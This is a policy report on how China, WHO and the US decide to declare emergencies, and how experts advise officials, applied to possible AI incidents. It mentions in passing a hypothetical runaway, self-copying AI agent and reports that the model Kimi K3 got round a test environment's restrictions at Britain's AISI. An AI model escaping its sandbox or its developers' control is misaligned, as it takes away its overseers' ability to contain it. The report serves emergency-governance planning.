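In China, the local government where an incident happens acts first, and higher levels take over as the incident grows. The Communist Party leads at every level. No published law names an official who decides that an AI incident is an emergency, but the general emergency law is broad enough to let officials stop the use of an AI system. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, would probably coordinate the response. The biggest risk is that bad news reaches higher levels too slowly, as it did in Wuhan at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

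### Who leads at each level of severity

The main statute is the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), known in English as the Emergency Response Law. The Standing Committee, which legislates when the full Congress is not meeting, passed it in 2007 and revised it in June 2024. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security" incidents such as terrorism. Officials sort the first three kinds into four classes of severity.

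The 2007 text of the *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China*, in the translation published by the National Health Commission (2019), combined "unified leadership" with "responsibility at different levels and, chiefly, territorial jurisdiction". In practice, a county government must act at once and report to the level above. If it cannot control the harm, a higher government takes charge.

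The national emergency plan of February 2025, the CPC Central Committee and State Council's *国家突发事件总体应急预案*, assigns command according to officials' first judgement of severity. (The State Council is China's cabinet.)

| First judgement | Who normally commands the response |
|---|---|
| General | County |
| Relatively serious | City |
| Serious | Province |
| Especially serious | Province, while the Party leadership and the State Council make the main decisions |

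If an incident crosses an administrative boundary, the governments on both sides respond jointly or the level above them takes over. The central government can also set up a national command.

A county that rates an incident as general therefore keeps control of it, which tempts officials to rate incidents too low. To counter this, the plan requires them to immediately report anything that might become serious, whatever its current rating. They must also raise the response level "decisively" for improbable but extreme events, which could include loss of control over AI. Whoever starts a response is responsible for ending it, so it is clearer who can end a response than under the American Kill Switch bill.

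### An emergency response is not a state of emergency

China uses separate four-level scales for warnings and responses. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), officials use colours from blue to red to warn of a foreseeable threat, and numbered response levels once an event has occurred. Governments from the county upwards can issue warnings and start responses.

Starting an emergency response works as a declaration because it gives the government in charge legal powers. After an accident, that government can seal off an area, ban the use of equipment, or suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. The equipment ban could plausibly cover the servers that run an AI model. British ministers would probably need emergency regulations to do the same.

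A state of emergency is a separate constitutional step for especially serious incidents that ordinary measures cannot control. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on one for the whole country or an entire province, and the President proclaims it. The State Council can decide on one for part of a province, but governors and mayors cannot.

China did not declare a state of emergency even over Covid-19 (Changhao, 2025). Ordinary law did not penalise most people who broke the pandemic rules, so the police stretched a provision meant for states of emergency to cover them.

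### The Party's role

Under the Emergency Response Law, Party committees lead and governments are responsible. The Party secretary of a city or province outranks its mayor or governor. The government issues an order in its own name, but the Party secretary usually has more say over whether to issue it.

The 2025 plan names the Party and the government together at almost every step. Their most senior local officials jointly head the emergency command, which can appoint a group of experts to advise it. In a national emergency, the Party's propaganda department may help run public announcements. This arrangement prevents some disputes between politicians and officials, but it gives experts few independent ways to raise an alarm.

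### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

China had prepared for an outbreak like the one in Wuhan. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, it built an online system through which doctors could report directly to the national disease control centre. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) reports that in July 2019 health officials rehearsed the arrival of a novel coronavirus. Five months later the head of the national centre learned of the Wuhan outbreak from social media.

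| Date | What people knew and did |
|---|---|
| 27 December | A Wuhan hospital reports unusual pneumonia cases to district disease control staff |
| 30 December | Doctors, among them Ai Fen and Li Wenliang, privately warn colleagues of a SARS-like illness; city health officials send hospitals an internal notice |
| 31 December | City officials decide to close a seafood market linked to the cases and issue a first public notice; experts arrive from Beijing |
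| 1–3 January | Police announce action against eight people for spreading rumours, and reprimand Li; national laboratories study the virus |
| 7 January | Xi Jinping gives instructions on the outbreak to the Party's top leadership, by his own later account |
| 14 January | The National Health Commission tells provincial health officials to prepare |
| 20 January | Beijing's experts confirm publicly that the virus spreads between people, and the government brings it under the infectious diseases law |
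| 22 January | Hubei, Wuhan's province, starts a level II response |
| 23 January | Wuhan closes its transport links |
| 24 January | Hubei moves to level I, the highest |

Hubei's health authorities worked with the city's from early on, yet the province took more than three weeks to start a formal response.

The common account that Wuhan hid the outbreak from Beijing is only partly right. Local officials did punish doctors and try to contain the news, and the direct reporting system failed. But central experts were in the city by New Year's Eve, and laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing soon had genetic sequences of the virus. Yang argues that both officials and experts too readily believed that people were catching the disease from animals at the market, and so underestimated the risk of spread from person to person. Outsiders helped to correct them. Specialists from Hong Kong and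 Taiwan visited in mid-January and asked pointed questions about particular cases, and Thailand and Japan found infected travellers.

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, defended the city on state television on 27 January, saying that a local government could disclose information about the outbreak only after it received authorisation. He had a point, because the infectious diseases law then allowed only national and provincial authorities to issue outbreak warnings and release data, as Changhao explains. But the Emergency Response Law let local governments issue warnings about public health emergencies, and it was unclear which law took priority. An official worried about their career would naturally choose the more cautious reading. The need for authorisation also does not explain why the city let a banquet for some 40,000 families go ahead on 18 January, since officials could have cancelled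 it without disclosing anything.

### Reporting past a superior and acting early

The 2007 law already allowed a county government to bypass its immediate superior and report to a higher level "when necessary", but this permission alone was not enough. The 2024 revision kept that rule and added a duty to report directly online where possible. It also prohibits officials from telling others to conceal an incident and from obstructing their reports.

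Lawmakers changed the health laws more. Under the revised infectious diseases law, in force since September 2025, medical staff must report a new or unexplained disease within two hours. Local governments may impose the strictest class of controls on such a disease, a decision that previously belonged to the State Council. They may also take emergency measures against a major epidemic before telling their superiors, whose approval they once needed first. Both powers are forms of pre-delegated authority and directly address the mayor's complaint.

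The NPC Standing Committee's Public Health Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法*, 2025) requires a local health department that learns of a likely emergency to tell both its own government and the national health authorities. A mayor therefore cannot lawfully hold the news back while deciding what to do.

The law also divides the decision. Disease control staff recommend a warning or a response, the health department has experts assess it, and the government decides. The government may choose whether to warn of a possible emergency, but once disease control staff find that one has occurred, it must "immediately decide" to start a response, which leaves it less room to refuse.

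People who report a suspected emergency to the authorities in good faith are not liable if they turn out to be wrong. This rule might not have protected Li Wenliang, who warned his former classmates in a private chat. The law still punishes people who deliberately spread false information, so a doctor in his position would depend on the police accepting that the warning was honest.

Yang expects China to handle its next outbreak better than the one in Wuhan, but thinks the first days, when much is uncertain, will be the hardest. Officials can still damage their careers by passing on bad news, and a ban on concealment works only if someone is willing to enforce it against the people in charge.

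### Fast decisions, slow warnings

Once Beijing was convinced, it moved faster than most governments could have. Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, closed its transport links within three days of the announcement on 20 January. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. Workers built a 1,000-bed hospital in under two weeks, and other provinces and the military sent more than 40,000 medical staff to Hubei.

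The same chain of command can spread a mistake across the country. ChinaTalk's *How China's Preparing for the Next Pandemic* warns that "a bad call at the top can misdirect the entire system", whereas one American state's error need not affect the others. Leaders in Beijing, like provincial officials, may not welcome bad news. The legislature put revision of the infectious diseases law on its agenda in April 2020 but did not finish it until 2025. Yang attributes part of the delay to the zero-Covid policy, which depended on celebrating success rather than examining the early failures.

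Mobilising quickly does not make up for starting late when a threat is multiplying. Wuhan lost about three weeks between the first internal notices and public confirmation that the virus spread between people, and an AI agent that copies itself could do its damage in a day.

### Who would handle an AI incident

The 2025 emergency plan mentions AI once, including "AI security" in a long list of things officials should monitor, along with earthquakes, epidemics, plant pests and unusual movements in financial markets. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. They may be, but one entry in such a broad list is weak evidence. The plan does not make AI a separate type of incident or name a body to lead the response.

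The plan's closest category to an AI incident is cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, which it treats as accidents and assigns to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC is also a Party office under a commission that Xi chairs, so the internet regulator and the Party's internet policy staff are largely the same people. Other bodies would lead or assist depending on what had gone wrong.

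| Body | When it would be involved |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | An agent breaks into networks, or a model leaks data |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Telecoms networks fail or need to be cut off |
| Ministry of Public Security | A criminal may be using the system, or public order is at risk |
| Ministry of Emergency Management | An AI-controlled factory or mine has an accident |

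Under rules in force since November 2025, most companies must report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour and must also tell the police. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a guide to generative AI emergencies, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guide is for companies, not governments. Zhang and colleagues describe it as China's first attempt at a structured playbook for such emergencies. They conclude that existing rules mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparations for catastrophes remain underdeveloped.

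Suppose the runaway hospital agent described earlier is in Wuhan, in Hubei province, the two banks are in neighbouring Hunan, and the model's developer is in Beijing. The hospital's district might see a minor computer fault and rate it as "general". Hubei could order its hospitals to disconnect the agent, but it has no authority over a company in Beijing. Only the central government has authority over both provinces and Beijing, so even a modest AI incident could need a central decision within hours. In practice, the CAC would probably phone the developer, and few Chinese companies would refuse its request.

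The decision to declare an AI emergency depends on someone reporting the problem. An engineer who raises a false alarm about a model has less protection than a doctor who raises one about a virus, because the Emergency Response Law bans obstructing reports but does not exempt mistaken reporters from liability. A city that has invested in a local AI company would also have a reason to downplay a problem. Applying the health law's protection for mistaken reporters and its duty to inform the national authorities to AI incidents would be an easy improvement.

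### AI law and official statements in late 2026

Chinese officials have discussed loss of control openly for two years. A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added "preventing loss of control" as a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a third version followed in September 2026 and covers AI agents and open-source models. The 2024 and 2025 versions are non-binding.

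Xi called for an AI emergency response system in April 2025, and in July 2026 he said that AI should "always remain under human control". Joint guidelines that the CAC issued in May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. Improper behaviour occurs in Chinese models as well as American ones. In August Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AISI.

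China had no general AI law by then, but Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that the country was speeding up research into one. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for faster legislation, closer coordination between departments and a platform to monitor AI risks and issue early warnings, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports. His article dealt largely with espionage, political rumours and cyberattacks by foreign powers. A platform designed around those threats might be slow to detect a Chinese model that had escaped its developer.

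## How do public health emergencies separate the experts who advise from the official who declares?

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, and a committee of experts only advises. In 2022 the Director-General declared an emergency even though most of the committee opposed doing so, and in May 2026 he declared one before the committee had met.

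### From a first report to a declaration

The International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, bind 197 states. A government that finds an unusual outbreak must assess whether its effects are serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it might spread abroad, and whether it might lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always require notification.

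WHO can ask a government to verify a news report or a doctor's message without waiting for the government to come forward. The government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If it then turns down WHO's help, WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the risk is serious enough.

A Director-General who thinks an emergency is under way must consult the affected country. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee for its view and then decides, and the country cannot veto the decision. If they agree, the regulations require the Director-General to ask the committee what governments should do. Until 2026, Directors-General convened the committee before declaring an emergency, even when the affected country did not object.

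The legal term for such an emergency is a "public health emergency of international concern". It means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General has to consider five things:

- information from the affected countries;
- the four questions that governments use when deciding whether to notify;
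- the committee's advice;
- scientific principles and the available evidence;
- the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

The regulations do not rank these factors, so a Director-General can lawfully reject the committee's advice when the evidence or the risk supports a different decision. The committee has few powers of its own.

| Matter | Emergency Committee | Director-General |
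|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Cannot call one | Convenes them |
| Membership | Elects its own chair | Picks members for each outbreak from a roster of experts |
| Whether an emergency exists, or has ended | Gives its views when asked | Decides |
| Recommendations to governments | Comments on proposals | Issues, changes and withdraws them |
| Publicity | Writes a short report of each meeting | Must send governments the committee's views and a list of its members |

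A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless extended. Governments are free to ignore them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, governments cited WHO's declaration in emergency decrees, and courts considered it when reviewing restrictions, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026).

Amendments that took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025 created a higher level of emergency, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General declares by the same procedure. It applies to an infectious disease that is spreading widely in several countries, exceeds what their health systems can handle, is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requires a response from whole governments rather than health ministries alone. A high risk of the first three conditions is enough, so the Director-General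 could declare one before hospitals fill up. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments, and it is unclear what a declaration would mean for them.

### Ebola in 2014: nobody asked the committee

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity treating patients there, called the outbreak's spread unprecedented a week later and said in June that it was out of control. Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, did not convene an Emergency Committee until 6 August. Its members agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an international emergency, and Chan declared one on 8 August. More than 900 people had died by then, and the epidemic eventually killed over 11,000.

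The experts took two days to reach a view once Chan asked for it, but only she could ask, and the harmful delay was the four and a half months before she did. Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that senior WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's response that year found the delay unjustifiable.

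### Covid-19 in January 2020: a split committee and a week's wait

The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 January 2020, after Wuhan's reporting had been delayed by several weeks. It split almost evenly over whether the outbreak was an emergency. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus asked it to continue the next day, but the members still disagreed. Several thought it too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice. WHO knew of fewer than 600 cases, nearly all in China, and Tedros decided to wait.

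By 30 January there were almost 8,000 cases and the virus had reached 18 other countries. The committee met again and advised a declaration, which Tedros made that day. He could have made it on 23 January, since the regulations do not require a majority or even a favourable opinion from the committee.

The lost week probably didn't change much. The independent panel that reviewed the global response in 2021 thought WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January. But it also found that most governments spent February waiting to see what would happen, after WHO had declared the emergency and told them to prepare.

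### Mpox in July 2022: a declaration against the majority

The committee on mpox, then called monkeypox, first met on 23 June 2022, when WHO had reports of 3,040 cases in 47 countries. PAHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) says the committee advised against a declaration and Tedros agreed. He later revealed that 11 members had opposed a declaration and three had supported it.

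Cases multiplied, and Tedros called the committee back on 21 July. Fifteen of its 16 members met for seven hours without reaching a consensus, according to the committee's report (WHO, 2022). Nine opposed a declaration and six supported it, as he confirmed in Inquirer's *Monkeypox outbreak is global health emergency*.

The World Economic Forum's *Monkeypox* (2022) sets out the arguments for and against declaring an emergency. The arguments against were that most infections were in just 12 countries, cases in some of those countries seemed to be levelling off or falling, and the illness was usually mild. Almost all the patients were also men who had sex with men and had several partners, so health services knew whom to reach. The arguments for were that some countries were probably missing many cases, a few children and pregnant women had caught the virus, and it might become permanently established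 in human populations.

Tedros declared mpox an emergency on 23 July 2022. He told a press conference that the outbreak met the legal criteria and was spreading in new ways "about which we understand too little" (WHO, 2022). He treated uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas in January 2020 he had waited while the experts disagreed. The emergency lasted until 11 May 2023 (WHO, *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*).

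No Director-General had previously declared an emergency without the committee's recommendation. Mike Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, denied that Tedros had gone against the committee, because it had not reached a consensus. The headline of *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* originally said that Tedros "rejected" the committee's advice, but WHO told the journalist, Kupferschmidt, that without a consensus there had been no advice to reject. That may be procedurally correct, but it is a strained way to describe a committee that leaned nine to six against. Tedros's own defence, that "the committee doesn't decide," was better.

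### Ebola in May 2026: declare first, consult afterwards

On Friday 15 May 2026, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa. Uganda confirmed two cases over that day and the next, both in people who had travelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus consulted the two countries' health ministers and declared an international emergency early on Sunday. WHO's emergency committee met on Tuesday and agreed with him. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said that no Director-General had previously declared an emergency before the committee met, and that he did so because the need was urgent.

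The evidence on Sunday was limited. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases in the Congo, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and the two patients in Uganda had no apparent link to each other, so the outbreak was probably much larger than these numbers. By Wednesday, the Congo had 51 confirmed cases, and there were almost 600 suspected cases across the region.

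Tedros relied on the part of the regulations that applies when the Director-General and the affected countries agree. His reading fits the order of the steps better than one that requires the committee's advice first, and no affected country disputed it. A critic could still object that this advice is one of the five things he must consider, and he had none yet. If the Congo had disagreed, he would have had to wait up to 48 hours and then consult the committee before deciding.

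The declaration was already valid when the committee met, so it did not need ratifying, and the members could not have cancelled it. They did help shape the recommendations that Tedros issued on 22 May, which appear in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee has met since, and WHO (2026) updated the recommendations in late November.

WHO had advised against closing borders, because closures lead people to cross at unmonitored points and make it harder for aid to get in. Not all governments followed its recommendations. Within days the United States barred travellers from the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality, as Völkerrechtsblog recounts, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days. WHO can ask a government to justify such measures but cannot overrule it.

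WHO is also no longer the only body that declares health emergencies across borders. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, was consulting its own expert group about a continental emergency when WHO acted, according to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026). In August 2024, Africa CDC had declared a continental emergency over a new strain of mpox a day before WHO declared its own. A second body is useful if the first is slow, but governments may then receive two different assessments.

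### The American Health Secretary can choose the advisers

Under section 319 of the US Public Health Service Act, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can declare a public health emergency without a committee, after consulting "such public health officials as may be necessary". The Secretary chooses those officials, who may all be subordinates, and the Act does not require anyone to publish their advice.

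The declaration lasts 90 days unless the Secretary ends it earlier, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times. The Secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours. A declaration gives the Secretary access to an emergency fund, if Congress has put money in it, and more freedom over grants and staff. If the President has also declared an emergency or a major disaster, the Secretary can relax some rules for hospitals. The Secretary does not gain a general power to close businesses or confine people to their homes.

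The Secretary can declare an emergency quickly. Alex Azar declared one over Covid-19 on 31 January 2020, the day after WHO did, and Xavier Becerra declared one over mpox on 4 August 2022, twelve days after WHO. But an emergency can become routine when the official who declares it also decides whether to renew it. The opioid emergency began in October 2017, and Secretaries were still renewing it more than seven years later.

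If a Health Secretary overruled the government's epidemiologists, the public might learn of it only from a leak. Overruling the experts is harder to hide at WHO, because the Director-General has to circulate the committee's views with the decision. The report on mpox included members' reasons for and against declaring an emergency. Nothing comparable is public about the assessment behind the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models.

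### Secrecy, a yes-or-no choice and pressure from governments

The Emergency Committee meets in private, and its members have a duty of confidentiality. WHO's reports summarise their arguments without saying who made them, and outsiders know the counts on mpox only because Tedros disclosed them. Withholding names makes sense because an expert employed by a government may not want to contradict it in public. The case against routinely publishing the counts seems weaker. A health minister learns much more from "nine to six against" than from "no consensus", although Tedros worried that people would mistake a count for a vote.

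Privacy also makes it hard to tell whether WHO applies the same standard each time. Clare Wenham, a global health researcher, told Kupferschmidt that governments "need to trust that the process is the same each time". Faced with a divided committee, WHO delayed in 2020 but declared an emergency in 2022. Tedros could reply that the outbreaks were different, and that mpox had reached more than 70 countries by July 2022. That is a fair answer, but it depends on him explaining his decisions, as he did at length over mpox, and a less forthcoming Director-General could misuse the same freedom.

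The yes-or-no choice has drawn criticism for longer. The panel that reviewed the 2014 Ebola response suggested an intermediate level of alert, and so did the divided Covid-19 committee. When governments amended the regulations in 2024, they rejected a proposed "early action alert" and added the pandemic level above the existing one. So a committee that finds an outbreak worrying but not yet an emergency still has no formal way to recommend an intermediate alert. The best argument against adding one is that WHO can send staff, money and advice without any declaration, as it had for mpox. Extra levels also give officials more to argue about and can tempt people to pick a low one, as China's four classes show.

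Pressure from affected countries is the most serious of these problems. They can lose trade and tourism after a declaration, and WHO needs their permission to work on the ground. The 48-hour limit helps, as does a rule that a country may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement. Independent experts can also make it easier for a Director-General to defend an unwelcome decision, but they can have the same worries. During an earlier Ebola epidemic in the Congo, committees advised against a declaration three times, partly because they feared that other countries would respond with damaging restrictions, before supporting one in July 2019. The travel bans of 2026 suggest that this fear was reasonable, and they give the next government with an outbreak a reason not to report it.

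### What an AI panel would need

An AI institute or expert panel could play the committee's part, but none of the existing ones is ready to.

A body advising on AI emergencies would need more independence than most existing technical bodies have. WHO's committee members are outside experts, and an ethics officer asks them about conflicts of interest before they discuss an outbreak. CAISI's staff work for the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June order against Anthropic. AISI's staff work in the Cabinet Office and might have to judge an incident in one of their own tests. The EU's scientific panel comes closest to the independence needed. Enough independent experts would be hard to find, because many of the best experts on frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. A developer could be treated as WHO treats an affected country, which can present its case to the experts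 but cannot vote or delay their meeting.

Appointing standing members would also be better than WHO's practice of choosing a committee for each outbreak. A minister who picked the experts after learning about an incident could choose ones likely to share the minister's view.

Evidence would be harder to get than in public health. Laboratories in several countries can sequence a virus once they have a sample, and doctors elsewhere can examine infected travellers. When a hosted model misbehaves, the developer may hold the only full record. AISI cannot demand that record, and the EU's panel can request it only through the AI Office. Without a legal right to logs and test results within hours, an AI panel would mostly review the developer's summary. WHO's 24-hour rule for verifying reports is a useful precedent, especially combined with WHO's freedom to warn others when a government will not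 cooperate.

Someone would also need a duty to convene the panel. The 2014 Ebola committee gave no advice for four and a half months because it could not call its own meeting. An AI law could require a meeting whenever a developer reports stolen model weights or a loss of control, or whenever a set number of panel members ask for one. The EU's panel can already issue an alert on its own initiative, but the Commission does not have to answer. A named official should have to reply within a day and give reasons.

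An official could respond to an AI incident faster by declaring an emergency first and consulting the experts two days later, as happened in May 2026. But a WHO declaration compels nobody, whereas a mistaken order to shut down a model could disable hospital software across a country. An AI law could therefore let the official declare an emergency alone, which would alert other agencies and require the developer to hand over its records. The official could also order a shutdown for a day or two, but would have to obtain and publish the expert panel's advice before extending it.

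## Where does technical advice end and political decision begin?

Experts can estimate the probability that an emergency is real. How high that probability must be before the government acts depends partly on what the public values, and politicians should make that judgment. An adviser who says the evidence is strong enough to act has already judged how bad it would be to be wrong. The usual formula, "advisers advise, ministers decide", correctly places accountability with ministers, whom voters can remove, but it overlooks this judgment by advisers.

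### How strong is strong enough?

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A company checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison needs to be much surer than one checking a batch of belt buckles. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

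The philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues against the traditional view in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, finds the same problem earlier in the research. Her best-known example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists looked at the same liver slides years apart and counted different numbers of tumours. They had to classify the borderline slides, and each way of doing so made one kind of error more likely. People who test AI models face the same problem when they decide from a transcript whether a model was sabotaging its task or had misunderstood it. In Douglas's view, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they cannot replace evidence.

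### A threshold for declaring

The point can be put in numbers. Let p be the probability that an emergency is real. If it is real, declaring it avoids a loss L, after subtracting the cost of the response. If it is not, declaring it costs C, in cancelled operations and lost trade for example. On average, declaring is worthwhile when the expected saving is larger than the expected waste:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

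Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (L + C) > C, so the government should declare when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that shutting down a model would prevent $10 billion of damage if an AI agent is out of control, and would cost $0.5 billion if it is not. The government should then act if the probability that the agent is out of control is above 0.5 / 10.5, or about 4.8%. At a probability of 5%, the expected saving is $500 million and the expected waste is $475 million, so the government should act, even though 19 out of 20 such warnings would be false and most ministers would not want to defend those false alarms to the press.

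If a needless shutdown would cost $2 billion, the threshold rises to about 17%. A declaration that only alerts agencies and starts collecting evidence should have a much lower threshold. If it would avoid $1 billion of damage and cost $10 million when wrong, the threshold is about 1%. The question "is this an emergency?" therefore covers several decisions that need different amounts of evidence.

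Experts can also help estimate L and C. Engineers may know how much damage a shutdown would still prevent, and economists can estimate lost output. But somebody has to decide how to compare a postponed cancer operation with a day of frozen wages, and whether harm to a few people counts for more than a small loss to millions. Governments put a money value on lives when they plan roads, but choosing that value is also a policy decision.

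The formula also leaves out the option of waiting, which is often available. Suppose that six more hours of investigation would settle the question, but would add W to the damage if the emergency is real. Waiting is better than declaring at once if p × W is less than (1 − p) × C. With p at 10%, C at $0.5 billion and W at $2 billion, waiting costs $200 million on average and declaring at once costs $450 million. The government should therefore wait, even though 10% is more than twice the original threshold. If the delay would add $6 billion of damage, it should act now. A minister therefore needs to know how fast the damage would grow, as well as how likely it is that the emergency is real.

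### Can experts leave the threshold to somebody else?

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. One reason is that different people use the same finding. For example, a hospital and a video-game company may both want to know whether a model leaks data, but they need different standards of proof.

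Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so has still made a value judgement. This doesn't quite follow, because a person can be 10% confident of something without having drawn a further conclusion. Henschen defends Jeffrey in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* and argues that Douglas and others have failed to refute him.

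Gregor Betz, another defender of value-free science, proposes that scientists hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. But a fully hedged claim may be too vague to use. If the threshold is 4.8%, a minister learns little from "somewhere between 2% and 20%", and an expert who narrows the range risks being wrong. Advisers also rarely get to choose the form of their answer. Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion on this ground. An adviser who must choose between "likely" and "very likely", or between amber and red, has to round a borderline case up or down, and it makes sense to consider which error would be worse.

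Jeffrey seems right that advisers should aim to give probabilities, but Steele also seems right that they can't avoid some rounding. Ministers should therefore ask for numbers rather than labels, and experts should say where they rounded.

Advisers can also do more than report probabilities. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles. A "pure scientist" publishes findings and takes no interest in their use, while a "science arbiter" answers officials' factual questions. An "issue advocate" argues for one course of action, and an "honest broker" sets out the range of options and their likely effects. Answering factual questions is enough when everybody wants the same thing, as when a tornado approaches a town. When people disagree about what matters, or the evidence is thin, Pielke thinks advisers should either lay out the options or argue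 openly for one. He is most critical of "stealth" advocates, who push a policy while appearing only to report the science.

Shutting down a model may harm patients whom the runaway agent was never going to reach, whereas sheltering from a tornado harms almost nobody. The two emergencies differ in this way even though they may feel alike to the people responding.

### SAGE: ministers who "followed the science"

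During the Covid-19 pandemic, the role of Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) and the chief scientific adviser was to give advice, "not to make decisions or to tell decision-makers what they should do", according to a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Ministers blurred this role by repeatedly saying they were "following the science". The inquiry's November 2025 report, excerpted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), found that such phrases gave the public the misleading impression that decisions rested on SAGE's advice alone. The inquiry thought this might have contributed to the threats and abuse that some experts received.

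Ministers' requests were part of the problem. The inquiry praised the quality and speed of SAGE's work but found that the government had not stated its objectives clearly. SAGE could estimate how many people would need hospital beds under various restrictions, but to know which restrictions were worth examining, it needed to be told whether the government most wanted to prevent deaths, keep hospitals running or avoid a lockdown.

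Ministers also received too little advice of other kinds. The inquiry found little evidence in any of the four nations that substantive economic modelling reached decision-makers. In terms of the formula, ministers had estimates of part of L and very little on C.

The science was sometimes wrong. The BBC reported that Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections. A minister who claims only to follow the science has no independent reason to ask what happens if the science is wrong.

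SAGE did better at offering options in the autumn. On 21 September 2020 it gave ministers a shortlist of measures, including a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and noted that they would also need to consider the economic effects. Prime Minister Boris Johnson chose milder measures, and England went into a longer lockdown on 5 November. According to the BBC, the inquiry concluded that his indecision had let the virus keep spreading. Johnson was entitled to reject the shortlist, but because SAGE had written it down, the inquiry could hold him responsible for the choice. That would have been much harder if the scientists had quietly recommended what they thought he would accept.

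Delay had done harm in the spring too. The inquiry found that locking down one week earlier could have saved more than 20,000 lives in England during the first wave, up to the start of July 2020, as Dunton (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry*. The inquiry recommended that in future emergencies governments routinely publish their scientific, economic and social advice and the minutes of expert groups, unless there is a good reason not to.

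### L'Aquila: reassurance presented as science

By March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent experts to meet there on 31 March. In a phone call that police recorded, he called the meeting a "media operation" to calm the public. Before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy. Seismologists reject this, because even many small tremors release only a tiny part of the energy of a big earthquake.

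At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a major earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. The chairman asked about the energy theory, and the prosecutor later complained that none of the experts answered, according to *Updated: Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that the official's reassurance had persuaded some of the victims to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

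In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charges, which concerned 29 of the deaths, were that they had assessed the risk inadequately and falsely reassured the public. Many people abroad mistakenly thought that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. According to Physics World, the trial judge blamed the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's operation.

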